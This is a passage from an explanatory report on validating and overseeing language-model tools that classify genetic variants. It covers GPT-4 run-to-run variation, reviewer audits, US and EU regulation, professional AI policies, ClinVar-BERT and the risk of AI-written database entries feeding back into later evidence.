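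Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the 72 articles 29 times across three versions of the model. The results differed between runs on the same day (nondeterminism). They also appeared to shift from one date to another (drift) until late January, when performance steadied. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, and they later fixed the starting point of its random number generator. From then on, the provider's identifier for the system's configuration was the same in every run, but the answers still varied.

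The table adds up the answers to the second prompt over the last 20 runs, so each article counts up to 20 times.

| GPT-4's answer | Experts: pathogenic | Experts: intermediate or inconclusive | Experts: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 233 | 82 | 0 |
| Intermediate or inconclusive | 26 | 304 | 21 |
| Benign | 0 | 47 | 154 |

GPT-4 never confused pathogenic evidence with benign evidence. Its main error was treating unclear experiments as clear, in 129 of 433 readings (30%). A laboratory that gave PS3 points for every "pathogenic" answer would have credited unclear evidence about a quarter of the time.

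Some measures varied much more between runs than others. GPT-4 found 92.2% of the articles that contained evidence, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points between runs. When it called evidence benign, it was right 76.6% of the time on average, but the standard deviation was 8.6 points, so a single run could have given a figure as low as 60% or as high as 94%. Mass General Brigham warns that a developer who relied on a single test run could put an unsafe tool into practice.

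Only 47 of the 72 articles contained evidence, so the 92.2% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way for new articles, however many times the researchers repeat the test. A laboratory needs enough runs to measure the model's inconsistency and enough articles to represent its future work.

Aronson and colleagues concluded that the system could help curators decide which articles to read first, but could not make decisions automatically. When GPT-4 reported no evidence in an article, it was wrong about one time in seven, so a curator could not safely skip those articles.

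GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably read papers better, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The method still applies, because a patient's variant may go through the model only once. Two runs can each classify 90 of 100 variants correctly but get a different 10 wrong, so the answer for 20 variants depends on the run. A laboratory can find these variants by running each one several times and sending any that change class to a curator. Agreement between runs is weaker reassurance, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

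The researchers used a computing environment that barred Microsoft and OpenAI from keeping prompts for training. But they later published the test articles with the correct labels, so newer models may have learned them. A laboratory that wants to reuse its test set should keep the labels private.

### What a model update should trigger

A laboratory doesn't always know when its system has changed. It controls its own prompts and software, and it will probably hear about a new version of the model but may not be told what changed. Aronson and colleagues point out that the provider may also change the software around the model without telling the laboratory. The material the system reads changes too, as new papers and database entries appear.

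After an announced update, the laboratory should run the validation set several times before using the new version on a patient's variant. It should also run the same test on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced changes. A change to the classification rules, such as the arrival of version 4, makes the answer key out of date, so the laboratory has to revise the key before rerunning the test.

Comparing average scores isn't enough to validate an update. Suppose the old version classifies 180 of 200 variants correctly and the new one 184. The new version may have corrected 14 errors and introduced 10. If eight of those ten are uncertain variants that the system now calls pathogenic, the update could be worse for patients despite its higher score. Someone should read the system's arguments for all ten before the laboratory switches.

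An update may also reveal problems in reports that the laboratory has already issued. If the new version shows that the old one regularly misread a certain type of experiment, the laboratory needs to find every classification that relied on the old version's reading of such experiments. It can do that only if it stored the model version, the prompt, the retrieved papers and the model's argument with each case.

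### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Validation measures the AI system, but patients depend on the system and its reviewers together. Pathologists have a model for checking human review. *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026) summarises a guideline in which the College of American Pathologists (CAP) recommends that pathology groups have structured, documented and timely case review. The guideline covers diagnoses made from tissue, but a genetics laboratory could adopt the same principle in three practical ways.

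**Planted errors.** The laboratory inserts known mistakes into model arguments and counts how many the reviewers catch. This is the only audit that measures the catch rate directly, because it is the only one in which the laboratory knows where the errors are. The table shows what the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence from different results.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Plausible catch rate |
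|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | Above 90% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 59 | 59 | Above 95% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

A small laboratory might need a year or more to plant 59 errors without making them suspiciously common. Several laboratories could instead share a set of planted errors.

The result applies only to the kinds of error planted. Reviewers who catch every invented reference may still miss an experiment on the wrong transcript, so the planted errors should resemble mistakes the system has made. Reviewers may also be more alert when they know tests are under way. A planted error must never reach a patient, so the laboratory should use copies of closed cases or block the report until someone removes the error.

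In **blinded re-review**, a second curator classifies a random sample of finished cases from the beginning, without seeing the model's argument or the first reviewer's decision. Unlike planted errors, this can reveal mistakes nobody anticipated, but it takes far more work. If 2% of signed classifications are wrong, the laboratory needs to sample 149 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one wrong classification. If 1% are wrong, it needs 299 cases, which would take about 600 hours at two hours each.

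A disagreement doesn't establish who is right, so a third person has to resolve each one. Trained curators in the version 4 pilot differed from the expected class about 3% of the time. At that rate, 299 cases would produce about nine disagreements, which could easily obscure three real errors. Blinded re-review will also miss any mistake that both curators make.

The laboratory tracks the override rate, which is how often reviewers change the model's answer. This takes little effort and can expose a serious failure. Suppose the model gave the wrong class for 10% of variants in validation, but reviewers change only 2% of its answers in daily use. If the daily cases resemble the test set, at least eight in ten errors go uncorrected, even if every change is correct.

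A higher override rate doesn't show that review works, because the reviewers may be changing correct answers. A falling rate could mean either that the model has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading. Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations, because reviewers would catch fewer of them if they had stopped reading, but not if only the model had improved.

### Legal responsibility in the United States

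American law places most of the responsibility on the laboratory. Clinical laboratories operate under CLIA, a set of federal rules that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. These rules make the laboratory director responsible for the laboratory's overall operation and the quality of its results, including delegated work. A director who signs a report can't transfer that duty to a software company.

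The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to take a larger role with a rule issued in May 2024. According to FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*, the rule would have made explicit that a test made by a laboratory is still an in vitro diagnostic product, meaning a product for testing samples from the body. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports that the court found the agency had exceeded its authority and that the agency did not appeal. The FDA restored the earlier wording in September 2025. FDLI, an organisation for food and drug law, describes CMS and state agencies as the main regulators of these tests.

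The ruling doesn't exempt everything a laboratory uses. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* that the FDA's lenient policy covers only tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. It doesn't cover an interpretation program that a company sells to many laboratories. Whether the FDA regulates such a program depends on whether it counts as a medical device.

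States can add their own requirements. New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) requires laboratories to validate digital imaging of pathology slides and the laboratory director to approve the validation. Its guidance also mentions AI algorithms. Although the standard covers slides rather than variants, it shows how a regulator can hold one named person accountable for the validation of a digital system.

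### Legal responsibility in the European Union

European law has more detailed rules on human oversight, but they don't apply to diagnostics yet. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also help users remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, so it doesn't require a second reader for a diagnosis.

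The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including diagnostics.

Whether a program counts as high-risk depends partly on the EU's diagnostics regulation, which sorts products into four classes. Human genetic tests belong to class C, which the European Commission describes as high risk to the individual and moderate risk to public health. The regulation has lighter rules for tests that a hospital makes and uses itself, so the status of an in-house AI system is less clear than that of a commercial product.

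A system in use before August 2028 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A laboratory that replaces the underlying language model will therefore need to know whether this counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The rules could change again before then. LexisNexis's *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a proposal to move medical devices and diagnostics to a part of the Act with fewer direct obligations, but the 2026 regulation moved only machinery. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

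Even when Article 14 applies, it may change little in a laboratory. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law concentrates on AI providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A provider can display a warning, but the laboratory decides how many cases a reviewer must finish in a day. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the software has an override button, but planted errors would show whether reviewers use it when they should.

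The 2026 regulation also relaxed the AI literacy duty that already applies to laboratories. Organisations that use AI must now support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The trial of physicians who received flawed advice from GPT-4o suggested that training alone is a weak safeguard.

### Professional rules

Professional bodies agree that people remain responsible for what AI produces. NSGC (2026) says genetic counsellors must disclose their use of AI, verify its information and validate clinical interpretations. CAP Today's *Pathology and AI* (2026) reports that CAP told Congress in February 2026 that "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses". CAP also emphasises that local pathologists need to evaluate how AI systems perform. These statements do not set an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of test cases.

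CIViC, a public database of what cancer variants mean for patients, has much more specific rules. Its *AI Editorial Policies*, dated December 2025, let contributors use AI to find papers, correct grammar, format data and draft summaries. Contributors must read a paper before using AI to summarize it, then check every point in the draft against the paper. They may not submit text written mainly by AI, let AI decide what a variant means, or add references they haven't verified. They also need permission before using AI to create entries in bulk.

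Requiring contributors to read the paper first is sensible, though it gives up much of the time AI could save. It is also hard to enforce, since an editor can't see whether a contributor read the paper before or after requesting the summary. CIViC partly compensates by having an expert review every entry. If an editor suspects unchecked AI text, the contributor has to show that the text is based on real sources, and repeated violations can lead to suspension.

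The disclosure rule is weaker. Contributors may not conceal substantial help from AI and should answer honestly if an editor asks, but they don't have to declare it when they submit an entry. Someone who later wants to exclude AI-assisted entries from a test set may therefore be unable to identify them. CIViC mentions a possible future checkbox for AI assistance, which would largely solve this problem. The policy states that AI wrote its first draft and that people then corrected and extended it.

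### Choosing old variants to reassess

AI can also help a laboratory decide which old classifications to re-examine. Li, Li and colleagues built a language model for this purpose, ClinVar-BERT, which they describe in *From Text to Translation*. Laboratories that submit a variant to ClinVar often include a short written summary of the evidence. ClinVar-BERT reads the summaries of uncertain variants and estimates whether the evidence looks more like that for a pathogenic variant or a benign one. An expert can then start with the most promising variants. The study appeared in *Genome Medicine* in May 2026, according to BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026).

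Many summaries end by stating the classification, as in "this alteration is interpreted as a disease-causing mutation", and some laboratories use fixed templates that differ by class. The researchers found that models often learned the templates instead of the evidence. They therefore trained ClinVar-BERT only on sentences that another model had identified as evidence, and sampled summaries from many laboratories so that a few large laboratories would not dominate.

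ClinVar-BERT assigned the right class to 97% of the laboratory summaries held back for testing. The researchers then compared its predictions with large-scale experiments on five genes, which had sorted variants into damaging, intermediate and harmless groups. Only 48% of its classifications matched the experimental groups. It was good at separating damaging variants from harmless ones (AUROC 0.93), but barely better than guessing at separating harmless variants from intermediate ones (AUROC 0.55).

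The 48% is partly the result of comparing categories that measure different things. "Uncertain" means that the evidence is insufficient, while "intermediate" means that the protein works partly, and a variant can easily be one without the other. The 0.93 may also be somewhat too high, because a summary may already mention the experiment used to test the model. That is unlikely for the gene *LDLR*, whose experimental results had only recently appeared, and the researchers also found a clear difference between the two groups for that gene.

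This performance is good enough for choosing what an expert reads first. A high score should not add points to a variant's classification, because it restates evidence that laboratories have already submitted. ClinVar-BERT also searches for uncertain variants that may deserve a different class, but the most harmful errors are often pathogenic classifications that turn out to have been made with too much confidence. A laboratory could use a similar search to find its own pathogenic classifications that rest on unusually little evidence.

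### Telling patients about a change

A laboratory that finds a variant needing a new class takes on further obligations. Watts and Newson (2023), in *Is there a duty to routinely reinterpret genomic variant classifications?*, distinguish laboratories that re-examine variants routinely from those that wait for a prompt, such as a doctor's request or a new patient with the same variant. They found no professional guidelines that required routine re-examination. In its 2019 guidance, ACMG considered routine re-examination of a laboratory's whole database likely to be impractical.

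The duty is clearer once a variant's class has changed. The European Society of Human Genetics holds the laboratory responsible for re-examining the affected data, issuing a new report and contacting the referring clinicians. Appelbaum and colleagues, whom Watts and Newson discuss, go further and compare failing to reinterpret results to abandoning a patient. Watts and Newson reject a general duty to reinterpret every variant but support a restricted one.

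The strongest objection to routine reinterpretation has been the amount of work. Watts and Newson cite an estimate that reanalysing all existing patient data in Australia would take 70 years. AI weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model screens 10,000 uncertain variants in a day and flags 500. If a curator needs an hour for each, the review still takes 500 hours. If 50 of these move to a pathogenic class and each occurs in two families, someone has to contact 100 families.

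The laboratory normally informs the clinician, who decides what to tell the patient. This process can fail, as it may have done in the Williams case. Watts and Newson want laboratories to establish communication channels in advance, and they expect good consent arrangements to settle much of the question of recontact. A laboratory could also ask clinicians to confirm that they have received a revised report.

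The new report should state whether new evidence or an earlier mistake led to the change. If a model misread a paper and the reviewer missed it, describing the revision as scientific progress would mislead the patient and prevent other laboratories that use the same system from learning about the fault.

### When AI-written classifications return as evidence

ClinVar-BERT demonstrates that the text in ClinVar is useful training material. Laboratories submitted 2.1 million summaries between 2019 and 2024, and later models will presumably learn from the ones that laboratories write now. As language models draft more of these summaries, an error could return to laboratories looking like independent support. It might happen like this:

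1. A model at one laboratory misreads an experiment. The reviewer accepts the argument, and the laboratory submits the variant to ClinVar as pathogenic.
2. A second laboratory's model finds the entry and repeats the claim. That laboratory submits the same class.
3. ClinVar now shows two laboratories in agreement, which can earn the variant a two-star rating.
4. PathoMAN, which awards PS3 to pathogenic entries with two stars, counts this agreement as experimental evidence.
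5. A developer uses the entry to train or test a new predictor, which then appears to confirm the classification.

No new evidence about the variant enters after the first step. People can create the same loop by copying one another's classifications, which the discontinued criteria PP5 and BP6 encouraged. AI could make the loop faster and harder to notice, because many laboratories may use the same model and separately make the same mistake, and their agreement would then reflect the model more than the variant.

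Filtering out the conclusions, as Li and colleagues did, prevents a new model from copying the variant's class directly, but it doesn't help if the sentence describing the evidence is wrong. "Functional studies show that this variant abolishes protein activity" would pass the filter whether or not the experiment had that result.

Laboratories can weaken the loop by submitting evidence in a form others can check, including the paper, the experiment or patient, the criterion and its strength. Noting that AI helped with the classification, and which model version was used, would let others find related errors. When several laboratories agree, curators should count the separate observations behind the entries, not the laboratories. A laboratory that corrects a patient's report should correct its ClinVar entry at the same time, because other laboratories and their models will otherwise keep using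 the old entry.
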